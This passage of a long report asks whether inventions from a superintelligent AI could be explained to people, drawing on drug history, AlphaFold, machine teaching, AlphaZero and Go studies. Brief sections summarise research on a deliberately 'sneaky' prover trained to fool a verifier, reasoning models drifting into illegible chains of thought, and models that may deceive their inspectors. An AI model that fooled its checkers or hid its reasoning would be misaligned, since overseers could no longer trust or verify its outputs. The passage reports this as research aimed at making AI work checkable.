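Copying also rules out designs like Thompson's. Anyone could perfectly copy the 1,800-bit description of his circuit. But when he loaded it onto another region of the same chip, the circuit's performance fell by about 7%, and it also did worse on a supposedly identical chip. The circuit depended on details of the silicon that the description left out. A probe with that weakness might fail after a few generations, so its designer would have to make sure it worked from the instructions alone.

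A probe could copy itself reliably even if people couldn't understand its instructions. Reliable copying requires a complete description and generous tolerances, and a shape people can't understand can have both. A factory can reproduce the Princeton team's blots as easily as a coil, and they will work each time. Bacteria also copy themselves very well, though biologists still don't know what some of their genes do.

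A designer would also want a single part to do several jobs, because connectors and casings between modules add mass, and each gram needs 242 grams of fuel. The fuel tank might double as the dust shield, and its wall might carry the wiring. An engineer could not then change the wall without considering all three functions.

A 2005 experiment by Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon shows that whether a design becomes tangled or modular depends on what the designer asks for. They evolved simple logic circuits on a computer. When the goal stayed the same, the circuits usually became tangled. When the goal switched every 20 generations between tasks that shared subproblems, the circuits developed a module for each subproblem, because a few changes could then adapt them to the new goal.

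A probe would face similarly changing conditions. One asteroid might have plenty of iron and little carbon, and the next might have the reverse, so the probe would benefit from being able to change its smelter without changing its computer. The factory it builds on arrival, where weight hardly matters, is therefore likely to be modular. The tiny seed that makes the journey could be much more tangled, and so could the inside of each module. Manheim's "random set of actions" describes a Princeton blot better than it describes a whole probe.

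### What people could grasp

Suppose the probe uses known physics, its designer is willing to teach, and its factory is modular. People could then *use* it by launching it, although they might not be able to recall it.

People could check that the probe copies itself by watching it do so on a nearby asteroid, but this wouldn't rule out rare faults. If a fault never appears in *n* independent trials, statisticians can be 95% confident that its rate is below about 3/*n*. To show that fewer than one copy in a million loses its instruction to stop, people would need to watch about three million copies. They would do better to rely on an explanation, such as the arithmetic of a majority vote among the probe's three sets of instructions, and to test its assumptions. For example, if one burst of radiation can damage all three sets, the errors aren't independent and the estimate is wrong.

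A profession could probably *follow* the probe, with a specialist for each module and others who study how the modules work together. Some components would be like the Princeton chips, which engineers can simulate from known laws but whose shapes they can't explain briefly. The number of such components would depend on how much performance the designer gave up for simplicity, as Krenn and colleagues did with their neutron-star detector.

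*Reworking* the probe would be harder, but simulations would help. Caltech Experimental Gravity reports that some of Urania's beam splitters need a reflectivity accurate to about 0.1%, while others tolerate errors of 10%. An engineer can find these tolerances by changing one value at a time, without knowing the reason for them, and could use them to predict many ordinary failures. Predicting the combined effect of several changes would take a better explanation. People have already *discovered* the outline of the probe, but a 30-gram factory is far beyond them.

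If the probe used unknown physics, its users would have to learn the physics first, which might require only a long course of study. In *Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?*, Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026) raise the possibility that some AI discoveries will rest on new mathematics that an AI could communicate to other AIs but could not explain to people, though they give no example. The puzzling designs in this report relied on known theory or on an effect that Thompson could at least locate, but people had also supplied the components and the simulators.

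The most opaque part might be the probe's control system. It would have to deal with unfamiliar asteroids and broken machinery, light-years from any help, so it would probably include an AI. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov et al., 2026) argues that researchers might locate a pattern inside a language model, switch it on and off, and measure its effects, yet have no human concept for what it represents. It is not known whether today's models contain such patterns. If the probe's controller contained them, engineers might understand how the probe smelts iron and still be unable to predict which asteroid it would mine next, or when it would stop.

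## Would a cure for ageing be explainable?

The designer of a probe can choose parts that people understand, but a medicine has to work in a body that nobody designed. Biologists are still learning what many of the body's parts do. A superintelligence might therefore know exactly what its drug is made of but have only a rough idea of all its effects on a patient.

### Drugs that worked before anyone knew how

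Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899. Doctors could see that it eased pain and brought down fevers, and later that it could make the stomach bleed. Nobody knew why until 1971, when the British pharmacologist John Vane showed that aspirin stops the body from making prostaglandins, a family of chemicals that contribute to pain and fever. Prostaglandins also protect the lining of the stomach, so the discovery explained the bleeding too.

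Anaesthetics have taken longer to explain. William Morton, a dentist, demonstrated ether at a Boston hospital in October 1846. Around 1900, Hans Meyer and Charles Overton separately noticed that the better an anaesthetic dissolves in olive oil, the stronger it is. That made it seem likely that anaesthetics work by dissolving in the fatty membranes of nerve cells. But in 1984, Nicholas Franks and William Lieb showed that anaesthetics also block a protein from fireflies when no fat is present. Researchers have since found several brain proteins that particular anaesthetics act on, but they still can't fully explain how this makes a person unconscious. Anaesthetists manage by watching the patient's breathing, heartbeat and blood pressure and adjusting the dose.

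In 1949 the Australian psychiatrist John Cade reported that lithium had calmed ten patients with mania. Psychiatrists still prescribe it for bipolar disorder. It blocks at least two enzymes in the brain, and researchers disagree about which of them matters. An effective dose is not far below a toxic one, so doctors regularly measure the level in patients' blood. They can prescribe lithium and monitor it this way without knowing exactly how the drug works.

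Drugs like these are a minority. In *Identifying mechanism-of-action targets for drugs and probes* (2012), Elisabet Gregori-Puigjané and colleagues cited estimates that 7% of approved drugs had no known primary target (the molecule in the body that the drug acts on) and that up to 18% had no well-defined mechanism. They used software to predict the missing targets from each drug's chemical structure. When they looked through older papers, they found that somebody had already identified most of these targets, but the standard databases didn't list them. That left only 13 drugs approved in the United States without a known target.

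Knowing the target doesn't always give the mechanism, as lithium shows.

### Antibiotics from a neural network

In 2020 Jonathan Stokes and colleagues, mostly at MIT, described an antibiotic they had found with a neural network. They measured whether each of 2,335 molecules stopped the bacterium *E. coli* from growing, and trained the network to predict the results from the molecules' structures. They then used it to score about 6,000 molecules that other researchers had developed as possible drugs for various diseases. They tested 99 of the highest scorers, and 51 worked. One was a failed diabetes drug that looked unlike any ordinary antibiotic. They named it halicin, and it cured mice of infections that resist many existing drugs.

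The network's high score for halicin came with no explanation. The researchers had to find out how halicin works by experiment, and concluded that it disrupts the difference in acidity across a bacterium's membrane, which the bacterium uses as a source of energy. People could understand how halicin works soon after its discovery because they studied the molecule instead of the network.

Felix Wong and colleagues, several of whom had worked on halicin, later tried to explain the network's predictions. They tested 39,312 compounds against the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus*, found that 512 were active, and trained networks on the results. They also trained networks to predict which compounds would poison human cells. Then they scored about 12 million compounds. For each promising one, a search program removed atoms and bonds and used the network to score what was left, looking for a small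 piece that still scored highly by itself. Compounds that share such a piece form a class that a chemist can recognise.

The team tested 283 compounds and found that those in the predicted classes were more likely to work. In mice, two compounds from one class reduced infections with MRSA, a drug-resistant form of the bacterium Staphylococcus aureus.

A chemist can use this kind of explanation to rework the drug, keeping the important piece and changing the rest. But it explains the network's score, not how the compound harms bacteria. The team needed separate experiments to learn that, as with halicin.

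AI can also help with the second question. In 2025 Stokes and other colleagues reported on enterololin, an antibiotic that kills certain gut bacteria and spares most others. They used a program called DiffDock to predict where the drug might attach. The predicted target was a group of proteins that helps build the bacteria's outer layer, and experiments with resistant mutants supported this. Stokes said the work took about six months, when studies of this kind often take up to two years.

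### Protein shapes without a theory of folding

A protein folds into a shape that largely determines what it does. In a 2020 competition, Google DeepMind's program AlphaFold predicted most shapes about as accurately as laboratory methods can measure them. DeepMind trained AlphaFold on about 170,000 shapes that biologists had worked out over five decades. By 2022, the company had published predictions for more than 200 million proteins.

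People know some of the evidence that AlphaFold uses. It compares a protein with its relatives in other species, and two links in the chain that tend to change together as the species evolve probably touch in the folded protein. James Roney and Sergey Ovchinnikov argued in 2022 that the network has also learned roughly how stable different shapes are, which physicists would expect a theory of folding to include. But nobody has extracted such a theory from the network in a form people could learn. AlphaFold also predicts the finished shape without describing how the chain gets there.

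Knowing a protein's shape is enough for many purposes, such as designing a drug to fit into a pocket on the protein. A cure for ageing might require knowing how the protein folds as well. Misfolded proteins clump together and build up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease, and preventing this may require knowing at which step the folding goes wrong.

Software now designs new proteins too. According to Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design*, Anthropic's models designed proteins to stick to 15 targets, with little human help after the first prompt. Overall, more than 20% of the designs worked. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* reports that Anthropic puts the usual rate at 10 to 15%, and that two outside firms made and tested the designs. AAP's *Basecamp Research brings EDEN's antibiotic and vaccine design models to Claude Science*, a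 company announcement, claims that 97% of the antibiotic peptides (short protein chains) that another model designed were active in the laboratory.

These results are encouraging about whether people could check such designs, since a laboratory can find out within weeks whether a protein sticks to its target. They are weaker evidence about whether people could understand the method. The success rate in Anthropic's project ranged from 90% on one target to zero on another, and someone who understood the method should be able to predict which targets it would fail on.

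### An enzyme with no known purpose

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its AI agents had discovered a new enzyme system. The company had given them five examples of reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, and asked them to find interesting new ones. Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) reports that about 950 agents worked for 21 hours, gathered more than 200,000 of these enzymes, picked 3,500 candidates and wrote reports on 20.

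One of the 20 came from viruses that infect bacteria. A second gene and a long row of repeats, each about 200 letters of DNA, were next to the gene for the enzyme. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues report in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that the agent found the repeats by reading the DNA directly. They also found signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA, which partly explains how the agent detected them. During an infection, the repeats appear as separate pieces of RNA, so the virus probably uses them for something, but nobody knows what.

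A biologist can follow the finding in a minute, because the repeats are visible in the sequence. But biologists don't know what the system does, and no one has reported that the AI can explain it either. Its function may remain unknown for some time. In 1987, Japanese researchers noticed the repeats now called CRISPR, but biologists didn't show that bacteria use them to defend themselves against viruses until 2007, and didn't turn them into a gene-editing tool until 2012.

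Whether the agents found the system unaided is in dispute. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, told the New York Times that he and his colleagues had been studying the same enzymes for four years and had found the repeats more than a year earlier (The Irish Times, *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, 2026). They had not published the finding, but had shared drafts and data with Claude while using it in their work. Anthropic replied that it does not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists cannot read them.

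Another scientist in the field confirmed that he had discussed the enzymes with Mestre for years, so the Copenhagen group very probably knew about them first. There is no direct evidence that the agents benefited from the group's work, and Mestre accepts that the overlap could be a coincidence. Even if it was, people also found the enzymes, so the agents' finding is a poor example of a discovery beyond human reach.

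### The wheel

People can also improve a technology for a long time without understanding it. Maxime Derex and colleagues showed this in 2019 with a wheel that rolled down a one-metre track. The wheel had four spokes, each with a weight that could sit in any of 12 positions, allowing 20,736 arrangements. French students worked in 14 chains of five, and each student had five attempts to make the wheel roll faster. Every student after the first in a chain saw the previous student's last two arrangements and their speeds.

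Two things determine the wheel's speed. It spins up more easily if the weights are near the hub, and it gets a better start if its centre of mass is high and towards the slope. After the five attempts, each student predicted which wheel in each of ten pairs would be faster.

The average speed on the last attempt rose from 123.6 metres an hour for the first students to 145.7 for the fifth, against a maximum of about 154. The average score on the test went from 4.60 out of ten to 4.47, which is no real change.

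In another 14 chains, students could also pass on a written theory. This made little difference to the wheels, because most of the theories were wrong or covered only one of the two factors. Students who inherited a theory about one factor did better on questions about that factor and worse on questions about the other, since they mostly tried wheels that fitted the theory.

In *The roles of cultural transmission and causal reasoning in the cultural evolution of technology*, Saral, Ibáñez de Aldecoa and Derex went further with 900 new participants. Some of them adjusted four sliders whose payoffs were set at random, so there was nothing to understand. Their results still improved from one person to the next, because people kept the settings that had paid well. Participants whose sliders followed the physics of the wheel earned more, though in the second of two experiments most of that advantage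 came from the first three people in each chain.

Högberg, Lombard and colleagues repeated the original study with 90 people in Gothenburg and got similar results (*Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, 2024). They object that the experiment records what people do and reveals little about how they think. This is a fair criticism of the larger claims about human evolution. The students did better than chance on the test from the start, so they had some understanding of the wheel, but that understanding didn't grow as the wheel got faster.

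Some of medicine has improved in the same way. In the 1960s, about one in ten children with the most common childhood leukaemia survived for five years, and now about nine in ten do. Much of the gain came from many trials that tested different doses and combinations of existing drugs.

This method has limits. *Human cumulative culture and the exploitation of natural phenomena* gives the example of chimpanzees that sharpen spears with their teeth. They could refine their biting for generations, but biting crushes the wood and makes it damp, so eventually the spears would stop getting sharper. To make them any sharper, the chimpanzees would need a different process, which they wouldn't find by practising the old one.

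Feedback on a cure for ageing would also be very slow. Each chain in the wheel experiment made 25 attempts. If every attempt at a cure needed a 30-year trial, 25 in a row would take 750 years. So to cure ageing this century, a superintelligence would need a good model of the body, which it could in principle try to explain.

### Few causes or thousands

How hard the cure would be to explain depends a lot on how ageing works. In 1993 Cynthia Kenyon and colleagues found that changing a single gene, *daf-2*, more than doubled the lifespan of a small worm. If human ageing had three or four causes like that, and a drug could treat each one, a medical student could learn how the cure works in a week of lectures.

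A treatment with few ingredients can still need a long explanation, though. In 2006 Kazutoshi Takahashi and Shinya Yamanaka turned skin cells from mice into cells much like those of an embryo by adding four genes. They had started with 24 candidates and removed them one at a time to see which were necessary. The four genes change the activity of thousands of others, and biologists are still working out how.

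At the other extreme, the cure might consist of a thousand small adjustments. This is plausible because human traits often have many small causes. A 2022 study of 5.4 million people linked height to more than 12,000 places in the genome.

Suppose that each of the thousand adjustments lowers a person's risk of dying by 0.1%, and that the effects multiply. Together they leave 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, of the original risk. An adult's risk of dying doubles roughly every eight years, so a treated 70-year-old would have the risk of someone aged about 58. (The risk would still keep doubling, so a real cure would have to do better.)

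People could check this treatment as a whole but could not check its parts. If *h* is the death rate with treatment divided by the death rate without it, a trial with two equal groups has a good chance of detecting the difference once it has recorded about

31 / (ln *h*)²

deaths. For the whole treatment, *h* is 0.37 and the answer is about 31 deaths. With a thousand 65-year-olds in each group, that would take about a year and a half. For one adjustment, *h* is 0.999 and the answer is about 31 million deaths, which is roughly half of all the deaths in the world in a year.

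So nobody could confirm by trial that adjustment number 412 does anything. A superintelligence could not have discovered it by trial either, so it must have predicted the effect from its model. An explanation might still be fairly simple if the adjustments act independently. The AI could sort them into groups, such as two hundred that help cells repair DNA and a hundred that clear away damaged proteins, and biologists could study one group at a time.

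If the adjustments interact, the cure becomes much harder to explain. A thousand adjustments make 499,500 pairs and about 166 million sets of three. If one adjustment is harmful alone and helps only alongside 37 others, we may be no more able to say what it is for than what one square of metal is for in the Princeton team's radio chips. Such a cure would fit Manheim's description of a "random set of actions".

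### Thirty years later

There is a precedent for Manheim's worry that only decades of trials could rule out late harms from an ageing therapy. From about 1940, doctors gave pregnant women diethylstilbestrol, a synthetic hormone, to try to prevent miscarriages. In 1971, Arthur Herbst and colleagues described eight young women, aged 15 to 22, with vaginal cancers that are very rare at that age. Seven of their mothers had taken the drug while pregnant with them. A five-year trial could have followed all of these mothers and children without finding any of the cancers.

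Adding more people to a trial does not make up for running it for less time. Following 10,000 people for five years and following 1,000 people for fifty both add up to 50,000 years of observation, but only the second can reveal a harm that takes twenty years to appear. A cure for ageing would be even harder to test because nobody has ever lived to 150, so doctors could not learn from existing patients about any problems that first arise at that age.

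Software can certify a mathematical proof that nobody understands, but Hindustan Times points out that medicine has nothing comparable. It has knowledge of mechanisms instead. For example, Vane's work on aspirin led chemists to look for drugs that would reduce pain and spare the stomach. One of these was rofecoxib, which Merck began selling as Vioxx in 1999. That year, Garret FitzGerald and colleagues reported that drugs of this type reduce a substance that prevents blood clots without reducing one that promotes them, and suggested that this might be dangerous for the heart.

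A trial in 2000 found more heart attacks among people taking rofecoxib than among people taking naproxen, an older painkiller, but Merck argued that naproxen had protected the people taking it. In 2004 another trial compared rofecoxib with a placebo. The two groups had similar numbers of heart attacks and strokes for the first 18 months, but then the rofecoxib group had more, and Merck withdrew the drug. A one-year trial would have missed the difference, but the mechanism had already given a reason to expect it five years earlier.

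Knowing how a drug works can also give some reassurance. A drug that blocks one enzyme for a day and then leaves the body is unlikely to cause harm that begins thirty years after the last dose. Such delayed harm is much easier to imagine from a drug that permanently edits DNA.

But a plausible mechanism can be wrong. In the 1980s doctors knew that people who had irregular heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die, so they prescribed drugs that suppressed the irregular beats. When researchers compared two of these drugs with a placebo, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs died, against 26 of 743 on the placebo, even though the drugs did suppress the irregular beats. Regulators should want both a mechanism and a trial, and should be wary of a superintelligence that offered a convincing story in place of either.

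### A patient, a regulator and a biologist

Patients don't need to understand how the cure works, just as they don't need to understand how an anaesthetic works. They need to know how likely it is to help, what harms people have seen so far, the longest anyone has taken it, and whether they can stop taking it. The last two matter more than usual because a 30-year-old has far more to lose than an 85-year-old from a harm that appears after thirty years.

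A regulator mainly has to check that a cure is safe and effective. American rules already allow drugs whose mechanism is unknown, and require manufacturers to state this on the label. For a cure that healthy people might take for a century, a regulator would reasonably ask for more evidence. It could approve the cure for the very old first, keep records of everyone who takes it, and ask the superintelligence to predict measurements that doctors can make within a year or two. If hundreds of surprising predictions came true, that would be some evidence for the model behind them, although the model could still be wrong about the effects thirty years later.

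Biologists are the people who need to understand the cure well enough to rework it. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* argues that someone who copies a technique without knowing why it works can succeed while conditions stay the same, but may not be able to adapt it when they change. Over a century of treatment, conditions would change. Suppose some patients become anaemic in the twelfth year. If the cure has four ingredients with known effects, a biologist can work out which one is probably responsible and try a lower dose. If it makes a thousand interacting adjustments, the biologist could stop the whole treatment or ask the AI.

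## How well can an AI teach people what it has found?

A superintelligence that wanted people to understand its inventions could at least spare them the search for the answer, because it would already know it. Computer scientists can calculate how much searching this saves in simple cases. Researchers have studied harder cases through experiments in which people learned from programs that were better than they were.

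### Two examples instead of a thousand

Suppose a new glue sets only if the oven is hot enough. The oven's dial has 1,000 positions, and the glue stays runny below one of them and sets at that position or any higher one. To be certain of the cut-off, a learner has to know that the glue fails at one position and sets at the next. There are several ways to get there:

- Someone bakes the glue at positions picked at random and passes on the results. The two positions on either side of the cut-off both have to come up, which takes 1,500 tries on average.
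- The learner chooses the positions, starting at 500. Each result halves the range that could contain the cut-off, so 10 tries are enough, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024.
- A teacher who knows the answer shows the glue failing at 436 and setting at 437.

With a million positions, the learner would need about 1.5 million random tries or 20 well-chosen ones, but still only two examples from the teacher. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (2018) makes the same comparison using a cut-off on a continuous scale. *The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners* (2015) points out that a learner who asks questions needs more of them as the required precision rises, while a teacher never needs more than two examples.

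The computer scientists Sally Goldman and Michael Kearns studied this kind of saving in the 1990s. *Classifying the Arithmetical Complexity of Teaching Models* (2016) explains that they added a helpful teacher, who picks the examples, to an existing model of learning. If *C* is the set of rules that the learner considers possible, then

TD(*c*, *C*) = the smallest number of labelled examples that rule out every rule in *C* except *c*.

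The *teaching dimension* of *C* is the largest value of TD(*c*, *C*) for any rule *c* in the set. For cut-offs it is 2.

This definition doesn't include the time the teacher spent on the discovery. An AI might use a century of computing to find that the cut-off is at 437, then teach it in a minute.

### When the learner lacks the idea

The two examples are enough only because the learner already assumes that there is a cut-off. The teaching dimension, as *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* (2014) defines it, guarantees that only one rule in the learner's set fits the examples, but rules outside the set may fit them too.

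Suppose that too much heat ruins the glue, so it sets only from 437 to 620. A learner who has thought only of cut-offs sees the failure at 436 and the success at 437, and confidently concludes that the glue will set at 900. If the teacher adds a failure at 621, the learner will realise that no cut-off fits, but may not know what other kind of rule to try. The teacher has to introduce the idea of a band first. After that, the examples at 436, 437, 620 and 621 are enough to identify the band.

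Considering more rules can also slow learning. A learner who thinks any pattern of successes and failures is possible has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ rules to choose from, and for each position, one of those rules is wrong only there. The teacher would then have to show all 1,000 results, which is no quicker than trying every position without a teacher. People can learn from a few examples because they don't seriously consider most patterns.

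So a lesson may have two parts, one that supplies missing ideas and one that picks out the right answer among them. Teaching dimension measures only the second. Nearly all the effort of explaining the bomb to the sixteenth-century listener went into supplying missing ideas.

### Four grandmasters

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. According to *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, researchers could still recover many human chess concepts from its neural network. It might also have concepts that people lack. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for such concepts and tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all of whom had held world championship titles.

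They found the concepts as follows:

1. AlphaZero looks ahead before it moves. The researchers compared the line of play it preferred with lines it considered and rejected.
2. They searched the network's internal numbers for a weighted sum, using as few of the numbers as possible, that was higher along the preferred line than along the rejected ones. They treated each such sum as a possible concept.
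3. They found other positions where the same sum separated the good line from the bad ones, and used these to train an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero. They kept a concept only if the weaker version then did better on positions it had not seen.
4. They dropped any concept that they could describe just as well using patterns from human games.

The third step eliminated 97.6% of the candidates and the fourth eliminated 27.1% of the rest, leaving fewer than 2%. The grandmasters therefore saw a very select sample. But many of the eliminated candidates were probably familiar ideas or fitted only one position, so the 97.6% figure doesn't measure how much of AlphaZero's knowledge is unteachable.

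The third step also shows that a teacher can save a student a lot of search. After 50 passes through a small set of chosen positions, the weaker version played them as well as it would have after 10,000 to 250,000 more rounds of self-play training.

Each grandmaster first tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles shared a concept.

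| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25% to 47%. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, did equally well on three and got worse on two.

Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept, because four people are too few for firm statistics. They also say the lessons may have primed the players to look for strange moves in general. They could have tested for this with a comparison group, as they did when they taught the weaker AlphaZero. In that test, a copy that studied random positions from AlphaZero's games learned much less. Without a comparison group for the grandmasters, nobody knows how much they would have gained from any 12 surprising puzzles.

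It is also unclear what the grandmasters learned. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moves a bishop to a square where a pawn can chase it away, then retreats it to the square where the grandmaster would have put it immediately. This looks like a wasted move, but the pawn's advance weakens Black's king, and a few moves later White can give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still stand better. The sacrifice would lose if the pawn had not advanced. Any good player can follow that explanation. But when the researchers tried to say what this puzzle had in common with others for the same concept, they could only describe it vaguely, as exploiting weaknesses and placing the pieces better, and they warn that this description may miss something. The players could follow individual plans, and perhaps use the concept, without anyone being able to state it.

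In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, players sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move and then chose a different one. They had thought of the right move but misjudged it, and it is easier to teach people to judge such a move better than to teach them one they could not have thought of. These cases also fit the researchers' guess that AlphaZero differs from people partly in its priorities, such as giving less weight to how many pieces it has.

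### Go before and after open-source programs

Go professionals have been learning from AI on a much larger scale, though nobody designed the lessons. Shin, Kim and Kim (2020), in *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making*, examined 1.3 million moves that Korean professionals played between January 2014 and March 2020. For each move, they used the program Leela Zero to estimate how much lower the player's chance of winning was than it would have been with the program's choice. The average loss was about 3.5 percentage points.

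After AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in March 2016, professional Go players could study its published games, but their own play hardly improved over the next 19 months. In October 2017 Leela Zero became available to everyone, and similar programs and teaching tools followed. These showed the estimated chance of winning in any position, and how the program would answer a move it had not recommended. The professionals then played markedly better over the first 50 moves. Players who could not use the programs because they were on military service did not improve.

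Shin and colleagues conclude that people learned from the AI's reasoning and not from its actions alone. The data fit that conclusion, but players could also enter any position that puzzled them into Leela Zero, whereas with AlphaGo they had only the positions that arose in its games. Being able to choose positions might have helped players even if Leela Zero had shown only its best move.

Players showed no visible improvement from moves 51 to 140, where the fighting is most complicated. Opening positions are similar from game to game, so players can reuse what they learn about them. Middle-game positions vary much more, so the players may have found few lessons that carried over.

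Some of the gain could have come from memorising the program's openings. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023), a larger study, tested this with 5.8 million decisions from 1950 to 2021 and a different program, KataGo. The quality of professional play had changed little in 66 years and then rose sharply after 2016. About 60% of the players' moves differed from KataGo's choice, and these improved too. Moves made just after an opponent had left the program's recommended path also improved, as did moves after the twentieth, by which point 99% of games had reached a sequence not found in any earlier game in the data.

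Players also became better at inventing moves. Before 2016, the move that made a game different from earlier ones lowered the player's chance of winning by about 0.6 percentage points more than other moves did, after adjusting for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards the difference was about 0.1. Shin and colleagues say they have not shown that AI caused the novelty or that the novelty caused the better play. But players who had only memorised answers should not have improved in positions where there was no answer to remember, so the professionals had learned something general, whether or not they could put it into words.

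### Michie's test for a teacher

Donald Michie, who had tried to get programs to teach chess endgames to experts, proposed three criteria for machine learning in 1988. A program meets the *weak* criterion if it makes better predictions as it gets more data. It meets the *strong* criterion if it can also express what it has learned in symbols that people can read. It meets the *ultra-strong* criterion if it can also teach people what it has learned, so that they perform better than they would after studying the data on their own.

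The chess and Go studies don't quite apply this test, because no comparable group saw the same positions without the program's answers. Stephen Muggleton and colleagues came closer in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (2018). They used Metagol, a program that learns short logical rules from examples, such as that A is a grandparent of B if A is a parent of someone who is a parent of B. In the main experiment, volunteers saw examples of an unfamiliar relation in a made-up chemistry. They could not work out the rule from the examples, but they could apply it correctly when they read Metagol's version.

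The researchers conclude that some rules are hard for people to discover but easy to understand, as the cut-off example suggests. But the rules in the experiment were very short, and applying a rule correctly is a limited kind of understanding.

Lun Ai, Muggleton and others found in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (2021) that a true explanation can make people worse at the task it explains. Their volunteers played a disguised version of noughts and crosses, in which a player wins by taking all three territories of one island or three territories with the same resource. A program had learned rules for winning from various positions, and some volunteers received these rules as explanations. A fairly simple explanation helped, but a more complicated one, for positions further from the win, left people playing worse than those who had practised without help.

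Ai and colleagues propose that an explanation must meet two conditions to be useful. The rule it teaches must be simple enough for a person to learn, and applying the rule must take less mental effort than working out the answer directly. A rule for noughts and crosses that requires checking five things for every square fails the second condition if looking two moves ahead would take less effort.

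These limits depend on how the teacher divides up the material. In a later experiment on sorting, Ai and other colleagues (2023) found that people understood more when they were taught simpler concepts before the more complex ones that used them. Some volunteers rediscovered the well-known strategy of splitting a list, sorting the halves and merging them. A superintelligence could explain a complicated result the same way on a larger scale, provided that the result divides into small enough steps.

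### Training a model to be easy to check

An AI can also learn to write for its readers. Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tried this in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), using school arithmetic problems. They trained a large language model, the prover, together with a smaller one, the verifier:

1. The verifier learns to judge whether a written solution is correct.
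2. The prover plays one of two parts. When it is "helpful", it earns a reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier. When it is "sneaky", it earns a reward for wrong solutions that convince the verifier.
3. The verifier trains on the new solutions, including the sneaky ones, and the game repeats.

After several rounds the verifier was much harder to fool, and the helpful solutions had become easier to check. People had taken no part in the training, but they also became more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions under time pressure.

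Training for correct answers alone had the opposite effect. The model solved more problems, but people made nearly twice as many mistakes in judging its solutions. However, the model trained to be checkable gained only about half as much accuracy as the one trained just to be right. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a *legibility tax*.

*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) proposes to avoid the tax by dividing the work between two models. One learns to find correct answers, and the other learns to rewrite the solutions, keeping the answers the same, so that a verifier can check them. This resembles what Dana Moshkovitz and her colleagues did by hand for the Unique Games proof. The method can only work when a readable version of the solution exists.

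Ordinary training may be making models' reasoning harder to read. In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025), Arun Jose examined 14 models that write out their reasoning before they answer. In many of them, the reasoning drifted into text that neither people nor other AI systems could understand, though the final answers were readable. When Jose made a model answer using only the legible parts of its reasoning, its accuracy dropped by about half. But when a model attempted the same question many times, the clearer attempts were no more or less accurate than the muddled ones, so the illegible text may not have contributed much to the answers.

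Legibility training has two weaknesses as a way of teaching people about new discoveries. The verifier learned from problems with known answers, but a new discovery has no known answer to check against. The game also rewards solutions that are easy to check, which may still be hard to follow, like the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

### Models that teach, and new words

In *Because We Have LLMs, We Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025), Been Kim, who also worked on the grandmaster study, and her colleagues propose that a language model should actively teach people about itself in conversation, with their understanding as the goal. Researchers usually study a model by inspecting its internal workings. Under this proposal, the model would also estimate what each person knows, choose explanations to suit them, and check whether those explanations had worked.

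The oven example shows why the teacher's picture of the learner matters. A teacher who shows only 436 and 437 assumes the pupil is choosing among cut-offs. If the pupil is also considering bands, the lesson fails, and the teacher won't find out without asking a question such as "What would happen at 900?" The grandmasters couldn't ask questions either. Schut and colleagues suggest letting future players try their own moves against AlphaZero and see how it replies.

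Kim and colleagues admit that teaching through conversation is hard to evaluate. The pupil's replies change the lesson, so no two people get the same one, and a good result may depend as much on the pupil as on the model. They also accept that conversation gives a less complete understanding of a model than inspecting it does, and is a poor method for making high-stakes decisions about a model that may be deceiving people.

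A related proposal is to create new words. Chess players borrowed the German word *zugzwang* because describing the idea each time was tedious, and having the word makes the idea easier to notice. John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Kim argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using Our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) that people will also need new words for machine concepts. They want each word to be general enough to reuse and specific enough to convey something precise. An existing word would carry its old meaning and might hide what is new about the concept.

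They have shown that a language model can learn such words. They add an invented word to the model's vocabulary and adjust only the numbers that represent it until instructions containing the word produce the right kind of answer. One of their words controlled the length of the answers. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), Hewitt, Kim and others then asked models to define the new words. They tested each definition by substituting it for the word and checking whether the model behaved the same way.

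Some definitions that passed this test would still mislead a person. For a word that meant "answer in one sentence", a model offered "lack" as a synonym. Asking for a "lack" answer did produce a short one, but no human reader would have guessed that meaning. The researchers also chose concepts that people already understood. The reverse task, in which people have to learn a word for the model's concept, is harder.

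Naming a new concept may not help people much unless they are also taught what the name means. Muggleton's team found that people had more trouble with logical rules that relied on helper concepts with meaningless labels, such as "p1" in place of "parent". Any label for a truly new concept is meaningless at first, so the teacher would have to give examples until people learned what it meant.

### Understanding, or feeling that one does

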